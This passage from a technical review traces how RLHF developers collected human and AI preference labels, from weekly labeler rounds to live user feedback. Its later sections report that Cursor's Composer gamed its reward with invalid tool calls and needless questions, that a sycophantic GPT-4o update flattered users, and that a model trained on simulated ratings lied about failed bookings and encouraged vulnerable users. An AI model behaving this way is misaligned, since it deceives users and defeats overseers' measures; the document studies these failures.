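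The two policies differed in other ways too. The team took some of each policy's training prompts from its own set of comparisons, so the policies trained on different conversations. The online comparisons were the most recent, and Bai and colleagues expect that labeler quality improved during the project. During the online phase, labelers hired through Upwork could edit a response, and the team stored a comparison between the edited and original versions. These edits affected less than 10% of the online data, so they alone are unlikely to explain a clear preference.

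The experiment also did not vary the length of a round. A single batch of 22,000 comparisons, all from one good RLHF policy, might have worked as well as five smaller batches. Both policies were new, so neither had generated any of the responses that its reward model was trained on. The winning policy benefited from labels on the outputs of similar policies, much as the final summarization policy had in 2020.

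### Choosing labelers by their writing

Anthropic checked its labelers much more lightly than OpenAI had. It first invited US-based workers with a "Master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and listed the ones to keep, based on how sophisticated and varied their writing was. They vetted workers on Upwork in a similar way. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses well.

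Bai and colleagues chose to read a few conversations because the method was simple and intuitive. They had also tried more formal checks and found that these didn't suit open-ended conversations. Reading a few conversations is also quick, and the team didn't have to wait for test results before using a week's comparisons, but they do not mention speed as a reason for their choice.

OpenAI had checked its labelers by having several of them answer the same questions, but each of Anthropic's labelers had a different conversation. Anthropic tried having labelers review each other's choices, but people who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to judge. Frequent new policies also made the responses a "moving target". OpenAI had a similar problem in 2019, when its test questions stopped resembling the outputs of a changing policy. Weekly rounds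 leave time to check labels, but the standard for judging labelers still has to be updated as the models change.

The researchers later checked about 320 comparisons and agreed with the labelers' choices about 63% of the time. With the correction for chance used earlier, this comes to 26 out of 100, compared with 54 for OpenAI's summarization labelers. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor but suspect that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

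Anthropic's researchers had expected many varied comparisons to be worth about as much as a smaller set checked more carefully. The results suggest they were right, at least by the labelers' own standards. Labelers preferred the final helpful and harmless policy to professional writers on about 56% of the prompts, although many of those prompts were easy.

The labelers were instructed to reward only helpful and honest responses, but their standards for accuracy were weak, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. A habit that many labelers share can persist through any number of rounds, because each new reward model learns it again from the latest comparisons.

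The way Anthropic paid workers affected how fast the data came in. It paid Mechanical Turk workers a fixed amount per task and Upwork workers by the hour. The two groups of regular workers were similar in size, but those on Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80% to 85% of a week's comparisons. They chose to do more work, and per-task pay gave them a reason to finish each conversation quickly. The team found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay, which OpenAI had used for its summarization labelers.

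### When labelers waited for the model

Labelers sometimes had to wait for responses too. An ordinary chat model can display a response word by word as it writes. With rejection sampling, the system has to generate and score all 16 or so responses before it can display one.

Mechanical Turk workers earned less per hour when the model was slower. They told the researchers, who raised the pay for those tasks. The delay could also have revealed which system wrote each response, so when the team compared a model that used rejection sampling with one that didn't, it hid both responses until both were ready.

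The extra waiting probably reduced the number of comparisons each labeler could finish in an hour. RLHF policies avoid the delay because training has made high-scoring responses more likely, so one sample is enough. The team roughly estimated that its online policies performed at least as well as rejection sampling with 64 responses. Rejection sampling also makes the labeler wait at every turn of every conversation, while a policy is trained only once, before labelers use it.

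### Meta's fourteen batches

Meta applied the weekly routine on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons. Labelers wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, which usually continued an existing conversation. They also rated their choice as "significantly better," "better," "slightly better," or "negligibly better or unsure."

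| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 |

The last batch alone was more than twice the size of Anthropic's whole helpfulness dataset. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to hiring more labelers and to labelers becoming faster with practice. If a comparison took three minutes, including writing the prompt, the last batch would have needed about 12,500 hours, or more than 300 people working a 40-hour week. In their survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues call this kind of repeated collection effective but expensive and time-consuming.

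Like Anthropic's team, Touvron and colleagues thought it important to collect comparisons from the latest policy before training the next one, because distribution shift could quickly make the reward model less accurate. They cited earlier research for this risk and did not test it by training one version with fresh comparisons and another without.

The labels arrived weekly, but the team produced only five main versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, or about one for every three batches. Several weeks may therefore have passed before some labels influenced a new version.

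Policy training could be much faster than that. The team ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations, and each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. A full run would therefore have taken between 18 and 37 hours. Collecting a weekly batch of labels took several times as long. Reward model training, other fine-tuning and evaluation added to the schedule, but the PPO run was not the reason a round lasted a week or more.

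To save money and avoid waiting for people, the team used scores from the latest reward model to pick the best candidate policies, and brought in human evaluators only for major versions. This risks choosing a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model, so the researchers also scored the policies with a second reward model trained on public data. They had not seen the two models' scores diverge, and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. They also had labelers compare the old and new versions in the next week's labeling, to check whether the new one was worse without running a separate evaluation.

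In the final human evaluation, the largest Llama 2-Chat model beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%. This shows that the whole process produced a competitive model, but Meta changed too many things between versions for us to tell how much the weekly comparisons contributed.

### Reward model accuracy over time

Meta's reward models kept getting more accurate through the end of collection as they trained on more batches, even though the comparisons became harder. The share of pairs that labelers marked as negligibly different or unsure rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share with a significantly better response fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvements in Llama 2-Chat, which increasingly gave labelers two good responses to choose from.

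The final helpfulness reward model predicted labelers' choices 63.2% of the time on Meta's own helpfulness test set. It was more accurate when labelers had a stronger preference, choosing correctly on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one response significantly better, 67.5% where they rated it better, 60.9% where they rated it slightly better, and 54.7% of near-ties.

Average accuracy can therefore fall even if a reward model is as good as before. Suppose an early batch contains 40% significantly better pairs, 30% better, 20% slightly better and 10% near-ties. With the accuracies above, the reward model would be right about 70% of the time. If a later batch had the same percentages in reverse order, it would be right about 62% of the time. This could also explain some of the decline across Anthropic's three sources. A team that looked only at average accuracy might think its reward model was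 going out of date when the policy had improved and its responses had become closer in quality.

Results on outside data fit this explanation. The same reward model predicted 72% of the choices in Anthropic's public helpfulness data, even though Meta had built it mainly for its own data. The two responses in each of Meta's pairs may have been closer in quality, but Anthropic's labelers may also have been easier to predict.

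Other changes make it hard to attribute the trend to policy improvement alone. Meta asked labelers to start with fairly simple prompts and move to more complex ones. It also deliberately collected longer conversations in later batches. A harder prompt could make two responses more difficult to compare even if the policy had not changed.

Near-ties raise the question of whether a label is still worth paying for. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which labelers expressed only the weakest preference. Meta kept them, but used the strength of each preference in training. Its loss for each comparison was

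−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other) − m)

Here m is a margin, zero for near-ties and larger for clearer preferences. In one version, m was 1 when the preferred response was significantly better. If the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, the ordinary loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it rises to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.4%, and a larger margin raised it to 80.7%. Accuracy on near-ties stayed at about 54% to 55% in every case. Touvron and colleagues argue that clear pairs matter most for improving the policy. If so, as the share of near-ties grew, Meta got fewer of the most useful comparisons per hour of labeling, just as it was collecting the most data.

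### Why the teams kept old data

Both teams preferred fresh comparisons but kept the old ones. Anthropic mixed the data from every round. Meta started with public comparisons of other models' outputs because it did not have enough of its own, and kept using them after its own collection had grown. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign that these comparisons made the reward model worse, and thought they might make it harder to exploit. In these projects, keeping old comparisons seems to have done little harm, but relying on them was a problem because of what they left out.

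Meta got worse results when it trained a policy only on recent outputs. It fine-tuned the first four versions to imitate the best responses from rejection sampling, and added PPO after this step for the fifth. Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, and this version was worse than earlier ones at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems.

The team then started including the best responses from all earlier versions. The team reports considerable improvements but gives no figures. This problem concerns the outputs a policy imitates, and training a reward model only on recent comparisons would not necessarily cause it. Still, it is a reason for caution about very short rounds, since each covers a limited set of prompts and could miss a skill that nobody asked for that week.

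*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for Meta's next generation of models, each with new comparisons and new example answers. Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but it trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO) on only the latest batches. DPO adjusts a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without scoring new samples during training.

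It makes sense to train the reward model on all the data and use the latest data for DPO. A reward model has to predict what people prefer across a wide range of outputs, and old comparisons still provide some information about that. DPO makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. If both responses come from a much weaker model, DPO trains the policy on a choice between outputs that it might no longer produce. However, this division of the data does not show how quickly comparisons lose their value.

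### From weeks to numbered rounds

Llama 3's rounds kept much of the earlier routine. Meta deployed several models after each round and showed labelers responses from two of them. The models could differ in their training data and methods, so one might be better at code. Labelers could also improve the response they chose, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. When they did, the team got a ranking of three responses, with the edited version first, then the chosen one, then the rejected one.

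Editing takes more time than choosing, but it gives labelers something useful to do when neither response is good enough. It also makes the data less limited by the current policy, because an edit can add a better response, whereas a comparison only covers responses that some model already writes.

Meta reports six rounds for Llama 3 but does not say how long each one took, so it is unclear from this account whether Meta kept the weekly schedule.

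Both companies have continued to use hired labelers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a Meta paper on repeatedly improving language models in production, thanks colleagues for building an annotation interface and finding annotation vendors. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the ways Anthropic acquires data. A clause in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by the policy-comparison site ConductAtlas, states that workers on data platforms help improve the company's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The reproduced clause does not specify how often they do this or how soon their choices reach a new model, so the five weeks in 2022 remain the clearest public record of how quickly Anthropic turned people's comparisons into new models.

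## Model judges and product users in place of hired labelers

Even with weekly rounds, a policy can train for days without any new human judgement. To avoid waiting for hired labelers, developers can ask another model to compare the outputs, which takes seconds, or learn from what people do while using a product, such as accepting a suggestion or pressing a thumbs-up button. But a model judge can favor answers that people wouldn't choose, and users often react before they know whether an answer was any good.

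### Written principles instead of harmlessness labels

Anthropic was already using a model judge by the end of 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. One of their reasons was speed, because developers normally have to collect new comparisons when they change how they want a model to behave. Their earlier labelers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and they now wanted the assistant to explain its objections.

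The researchers wrote 16 short principles. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A model criticized and rewrote its own answers to harmful prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses to harmful prompts. For each pair, a judge model received a randomly chosen principle and answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better. The researchers mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

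The labels were the probabilities that the judge gave to the two responses, so they reflected its uncertainty. If the judge gives one response 60% and the other 40%, the reward model's loss is smallest when their scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.4. If it gives one response 100%, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the judge reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The team fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

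Hired workers found the resulting policies more harmless than those trained on human harm labels, but the test somewhat favored the new method. The team told these workers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, but had collected the harm labels before introducing that instruction. The labels no longer matched the goal, and replacing them would have required another round of collection. Principles are much quicker to change. When overtrained policies became preachy and started telling users that they were "valued, and cared for", the researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

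The team collected all the human and AI labels before reinforcement learning began, so the project did not test whether fresh labels helped. As a next step, Bai and colleagues suggested that a model judge could keep labeling the current policy's outputs while developers kept updating the reward model, which would fully automate the rounds that Anthropic had run with people.

### A judge at every training step

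Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used fresh model labels at every step of training. They worked with DPO and two similar algorithms, which usually learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Their method replaces that set with a loop:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask a language model which response is better, in both possible orders, and average the results so that position doesn't affect the choice.
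3. Update the policy on this comparison, then repeat with the updated policy.

Each update used a batch of 128 samples, and the policy's behavior changed visibly after about 2,000 updates. That is about 256,000 samples, slightly more than the number of comparisons Meta's labelers made in their largest week for Llama 2. The labels are never stale, because the policy doesn't change until they arrive. The judge's choices train the policy directly, so there is no reward model to go out of date.

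The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters compared this policy with one trained with DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons. On Reddit summaries, they preferred the policy trained on the judge's fresh labels 64% of the time and the DPO policy 8% of the time, with the rest ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. The method tended to produce longer responses, which people often favor, but raters also gave its summaries higher scores when lengths were similar.

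Freshness can't take all the credit. The fixed comparisons came from people, who had judged other models' outputs, so the two policies differed in who labeled their data and what the labelers saw. Guo and colleagues also tried smaller judges on the summarization task, with another Google model, Gemini Pro, comparing the finished policies:

| Judge used in training | Win rate against DPO on fixed human comparisons | Win rate against RLHF |
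|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82% | 87% |

When the judge was the same size as the policy, training on its fresh labels gave worse results than training on old human labels. Human raters saw a smaller gap, giving the two policies average scores of 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. The large improvement therefore depended on a strong judge, and some of it may have come from a small model learning from a much bigger one.

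A further run kept PaLM 2-L as the source of the labels but used a reward model trained on those labels to judge new samples. The resulting policy won less than 30% of the time against the policy trained with PaLM 2-L judging directly. This is consistent with the idea that frozen reward models go out of date, but a reward model may also be less accurate than the model it imitates, even on familiar outputs.

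*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model that judges responses during training, but has it score each response instead of choosing between two. The scores matched human preferences more often than the choices did, and policies trained on them did better in automated evaluations than policies trained with Guo's method.

### Fresh samples and a fixed judge

Open-source developers can rarely afford to have people label each new policy's outputs. In *RLHF Workflow*, researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois instead trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on public preference datasets and used it as the judge for three rounds of policy training.

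In each round, the policy generated several answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst formed a comparison. The team then trained the policy with DPO on all the comparisons so far and used the new version to generate the next round's answers. The reward model never changed, so the labels in every round relied on the same human judgements, even though the answers were new.

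On AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark of chat responses, the policy had a length-corrected win rate of 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset and 10.2% for the supervised starting model. These scores also come from a model judge, and the team warns that they depend heavily on how the judge is set up.

The improvement also depended on the reward model. When the team repeated the process with UltraRM-13B, a public reward model with a stronger bias towards long answers, the win rate fell to 20.7%, below that of ordinary DPO. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, this policy still scored slightly higher than ordinary DPO (24.3 against 22.4). When the team went back to its own reward model and added a length penalty, the AlpacaEval score rose to 38.1% but the Arena-Hard score dropped from 29.1 to 22.1. The team suspects that Arena-Hard favors long answers. Repeated rounds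 made the length bias worse, probably because the reward model stayed fixed and overrated the same kinds of answers each time.

Another reason to be careful about such results is that *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning on AI feedback to weak fine-tuning beforehand. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on demonstrations from a weaker model than the one they later use as the judge, which leaves plenty of room for the judge's feedback to improve it.

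### People still build and check the judge

Using a model judge removes the wait for a person to label each comparison, but people still need time to build the judge and find its mistakes. In the Constitutional AI project, Anthropic's researchers wrote and ranked 438 pairs of responses, which they used to test possible judges. Hired workers then made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the policies at different points in training.

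How long it takes to correct a judge depends on the kind of judge. Guo and colleagues could change theirs by editing its instructions, without collecting new labels. When they asked it to favor helpful and short responses, the policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking for "very short" responses reduced it to 40. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 with the "short" instruction and 3.26 with "very short." If a reward model has learned the wrong thing from human comparisons, developers may need to collect more comparisons and retrain it.

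Someone has to notice a model judge's mistakes before anyone can correct them, and this is harder when fewer people read the policy's outputs. Bai and colleagues warned that reducing the need for human feedback would make it easier to deploy models that people had not thoroughly observed.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) explores a compromise in which an expert comments on a limited number of fresh outputs and a weaker model uses those comments to judge the rest. The researchers measure how much of the benefit of full expert scoring this recovers and how many expert samples it takes. In the experiment on writing plans for alignment research, however, the expert was Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiment doesn't include the hours a human expert might take to review such a plan.

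### Learning from what programmers accept

Cursor, a code editor, trains models on its customers' behavior. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is

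0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when programmers would accept it more than 25% of the time. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on what the model could suggest next.

Cursor uses these reactions to update the policy directly, without a reward model. The calculation behind each update assumes that the suggestions came from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions before updating the policy again.

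In 2025 each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so a cycle covered roughly 25 to 33 million. A programmer needs only moments to accept or ignore a suggestion, so most of the delay must come from releasing the model and gathering enough data.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers benefited by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

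Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In live tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. On its page for the newer Composer 2.5, Cursor also describes releasing improved versions several times a day.

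The short cycle did not prevent reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer's request to a tool, such as a command to read a file, was invalid. Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

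Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. This holds only to the extent that the reward reflects what users want. The team discovered Composer's excessive questions through monitoring, which showed it making fewer edits, rather than through user complaints. They then changed the reward.

Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. The team expects reactions to take longer as models work on longer tasks in the background and users check on them only every few hours. Each reaction should be more informative, though, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

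### A heart on one message in a thousand

Most chatbot users don't rate the answers they get. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Llama model using the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave in Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. Their dataset of a million examples included about 100,000 messages with a heart. At that rate, collecting those 100,000 would take about 100 million messages.

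A reward model learned from this data to predict whether a message would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users left hearts. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the result does not show that the score stays accurate once a policy is trained to maximize it.

Meta still used paid annotators' comparisons for two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The team then trained three policies that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In live tests, the policy with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the policy with a weight of zero, and the one with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

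The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. With too much training on hearts, a model could learn to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The reward model also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. In Han and colleagues' own results, helpfulness and safety scores both fell, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight, although they state in their introduction that the 28% gain came while maintaining both. They considered a weight of 0.1 the better balance.

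### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

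In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed this data in combination with other changes in the update, including ones involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift, but that this feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

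In comments collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Lowe, who had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, said any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they could easily fail to detect a problem that the same kind of rating had helped to cause. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the new model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

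In its first statement, quoted in part in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI has not said how quickly it trained the model on users' ratings, so the case is not evidence against fast retraining itself. If users rate advice before they know how it turned out, their ratings can be misleading no matter how long developers wait to use them.

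### Harm that appears after the rating

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on good and bad ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would have given the rating long before discovering the lie.

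In another task, simulated users asked for support with harmful desires, such as a wish to use drugs. The researchers made only 2% of these users respond well to encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from details about them and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Developers would learn little about such a problem from average ratings.

Williams and colleagues also tried using a model judge to filter out bad conversations. This helped in some cases, but in others it led the policy to manipulate users in subtler ways. The users were simulated, but the researchers' argument requires only that a few real users rate answers this way, which seems likely for a product with millions of users.

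Asking for judgements later could help with some of these harms. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the user's decision before they rate the conversation. For example, a customer who asks a chatbot which product to buy would give feedback after finding out whether the product did what they needed. Simulating the outcome avoids the real delay, but makes the quality of the rating depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

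### Where people still make comparisons

Companies rarely publish how often they collect human comparisons. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its human preference data and a full account of how the developers collected it. Many new teams collect no human comparisons and use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead.

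The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, takes all of its rewards from a public reward model and uses no newly collected human labels. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, the dataset of labelers' conversations that Anthropic released in 2022, but training does not use the labelers' choices.

Human comparisons are still useful for training and testing judges. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains judges that write out their reasoning. The training data includes HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons and written explanations from professional annotators. A large model adds more detailed evaluations, and the researchers discard any that disagree with the dataset's original preference. They also use a separate part of HelpSteer3 to check the judges' reasoning against people's.

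People may also compare outputs only after training has finished. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert annotators compared responses from before and after a training run that used automated rewards. Nobody had to label anything during training, and the comparisons were used only to check the result.

Some tasks need no labeler, because a program can run tests on code or check a proof. Lambert finds that, apart from comparisons, developers now use human work mainly for writing prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Comparisons can be slow to arrange because buyers have to book labelers for mathematics and coding weeks in advance, and the vendor can't always move the dates if a team realizes it should collect the data later.

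## What human response time adds to a training schedule

Labelers took seconds to answer in some of these projects, while in others a round of labeling and training took about a week. The table compares the projects, with a dash where the developers did not report a figure.

| Project | Latency or round length | Human labels | Reward model updates | Who waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2017 | 3 to 5 seconds to answer, plus an unreported wait for a labeler | 5,500 comparisons per game | Continuous | Labelers, when clips ran out |
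| GPT-2 summarization, 2019 | About 30 minutes per label | Up to 60,000 four-way choices per run | 20 | Training, when labels fell behind |
| Summarization, 2020 | – | 64,832 comparisons | 4 | – |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | – | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | – | – |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Rounds of about a week | 22,000 comparisons from the weekly rounds | About 5 | Labelers, when responses were slow |
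| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | Weekly batches | 1,418,091 comparisons | – | – |
| Llama 3, 2024 | – | – | 6 | – |

The half-hour delay in Ziegler and colleagues' project is the time it took to get one question answered, while the one-week delay in Bai and colleagues' project is the length of a whole round. The figure of about five updates is inferred from five weeks of roughly weekly retraining.

Among teams with both figures available, those with longer delays updated the reward model less often. This makes sense if each update requires a separate wait for labelers, because the waits add up quickly.

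### Adding up the rounds

Suppose a team collects labels in batches and finishes each step before starting the next. If the labelers together return μ labels an hour, a batch of n labels takes n/μ hours. Each round also has a delay ℓ that doesn't depend on batch size, which includes the time before labelers start work and the time spent checking their answers. Training the reward model takes t_R and training the policy takes t_P, so one round lasts n/μ + ℓ + t_R + t_P.

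Over K rounds, the batches add up to N labels in total, while the delay and the two training times recur in every round. The whole schedule therefore takes

T = N/μ + K(ℓ + t_R + t_P)

The batches don't have to be the same size. More labels lengthen only N/μ, and more rounds lengthen only the rest.

This example uses the 60,000 labels of the largest 2019 runs and a throughput of 2,000 labels an hour, which is inferred from how that system worked, not reported. It leaves out training time. The half-hour delay is the typical latency that OpenAI gave for its labels. The two-day delay is an assumption, meant to represent a vendor that checks each batch before returning it. Twenty rounds match the number of reward models in 2019, and four match the number in 2020.

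| Rounds | Delay per round | Labeling time | Total delay | Whole schedule | Schedule with twice the labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 minutes | 30 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours | 25 hours |
| 20 | 2 days (assumed) | 30 hours | 40 days | 41.3 days | 40.6 days |
| 4 | 2 days (assumed) | 30 hours | 8 days | 9.3 days | 8.6 days |

Doubling the labelers saves 15 hours in every row, because it halves only the 30 hours of labeling. That is more than a third of the 40-hour schedule but less than 2% of the 41-day one. A team on the 41-day schedule would save far more time by cutting the number of rounds, or by persuading its vendor to return each batch a day earlier, which would save 20 days.

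Comparing the delay with the time it takes to label one batch is a simple test of whether hiring more labelers will help. With 20 rounds, each batch has 3,000 labels and takes an hour and a half, three times the half-hour delay. With four rounds, a batch takes seven and a half hours, and the two-day delay is more than six times as long.

When the delay takes up most of the schedule, extra checking adds relatively little time. Collecting three labels per comparison, which Stiennon and colleagues usually avoided, would add 60 hours of labeling in the four-round example and extend the schedule from 9.3 days to 11.8. A team might still decide against the extra labels because of their cost, but the deadline wouldn't justify that decision.

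All these figures assume that people label around the clock. If they worked at the same speed but only eight hours a day, the 30 hours of labeling would take nearly four days.

### Putting training time back

Training can easily take longer than waiting for labelers. The larger summarization policy of 2020 needed about 320 GPU-days, or five days on an assumed 64 GPUs. Four such runs would take 20 days, compared with eight days of delay in the example. The 20-day figure overstates how long the real project spent training policies, because its policies for earlier rounds were smaller.

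More rounds don't always mean more policy training. Stiennon et al. and Bai et al. started a new policy in each round, so every round added a full t_P. In the 2019 system, 20 reward models shared a single run of two million episodes, so updating the reward model more often divided the run into shorter pieces without making it longer.

The total amount of reward model training increases with the number of batches if the team starts from scratch each time and makes one pass through all the labels so far, as Ziegler and colleagues did. With 20 equal batches of 3,000, the training passes cover 630,000 labels in total, because each round reuses the earlier labels. With four batches of 15,000, they cover 150,000. In the formula, t_R should therefore be an average over the rounds, and that average depends on how many labels have accumulated.

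### How many questions must be open at once

An online system can avoid a separate wait for every batch by keeping many questions open. Little's law gives the number it needs:

outstanding queries = throughput × latency

At 2,000 answers an hour and half an hour per question, an average of 1,000 questions are open.

Ziegler and colleagues set that number as a minimum, so the actual number could be higher. At the 5,000 labels an hour that Scale AI described, a half-hour latency would leave 2,500 questions unanswered at any time, and collecting 60,000 labels would take 12 hours instead of 30.

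By the same law, this design would not have worked with a two-day latency. To receive 2,000 labels an hour, the system would have needed 96,000 open questions, more than the 60,000 in the entire run. It would have sent every question before the first answer came back, making the collection offline. If the team had kept to 1,000 open questions, it would have received about 21 labels an hour and waited 120 days for all 60,000.

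Finished labels can also wait for the next retraining. Anthropic's weekly rounds each brought in about 4,400 comparisons. If these arrived evenly, each waited half a week on average, and about 2,200 were waiting at a typical moment. Faster labelers would not have shortened that wait, because the retraining schedule determined it.

### Training while people answer

The formula for T assumes that training stops while people work. A team can overlap the two, so that a round takes only as long as the slower activity. In the four-round example, labeling and delay take 55.5 hours per round. If training the reward model and policy takes another 48 hours per round, the four rounds take a little over 17 days in sequence. If labelers instead work on the next batch while the current policy trains, the four rounds take about 11 days, including the final training run.

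Overlapping labeling with training saves time, but labelers then judge outputs from an older policy. The second batch has to come from the starting model again, because the first policy is still training. Every later batch is also one policy behind. When the team starts training the fourth policy, for example, the newest outputs labelers have judged come from the second policy, rather than from the third as they would if labeling and training were done in sequence.

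An online run has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the policy keeps training while labelers answer questions. In the earlier example of the 2019 schedule, with an assumed 10,000 initial labels, the run starts at one label per 20 episodes. At that rate, 1,000 outstanding labels correspond to 20,000 episodes, or 1% of the run.

The assumed number of initial labels doesn't change this much. With 30,000 instead of 10,000, the figure would be about 33,000 episodes, or 1.7%. In the summarization runs, PPO processed 512 episodes at a time, so 20,000 episodes is about 39 batches of policy training. On Atari, the policy made only about 0.005% of a run's updates while a labeler answered.

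Developers can control how stale the labels become by choosing how many questions to keep open. If they double the number, the policy trains for twice as many episodes before the answers arrive. Throughput also doubles if latency stays the same and there are enough labelers. If they set a low limit and pause when answers are late, as the 2019 system did, the labels stay fresher but expensive hardware sits idle.

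A contract can also force a team to overlap labeling with training. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which the first weeks go to calibration and the team hopes for its largest improvements in the later weeks. A team new to the work may not have a better policy ready by then, but the batches keep coming, so it has to keep paying for comparisons of outputs from models it has little confidence in. This keeps deliveries on schedule but wastes some of the labels.

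### Speeding up everything except the people

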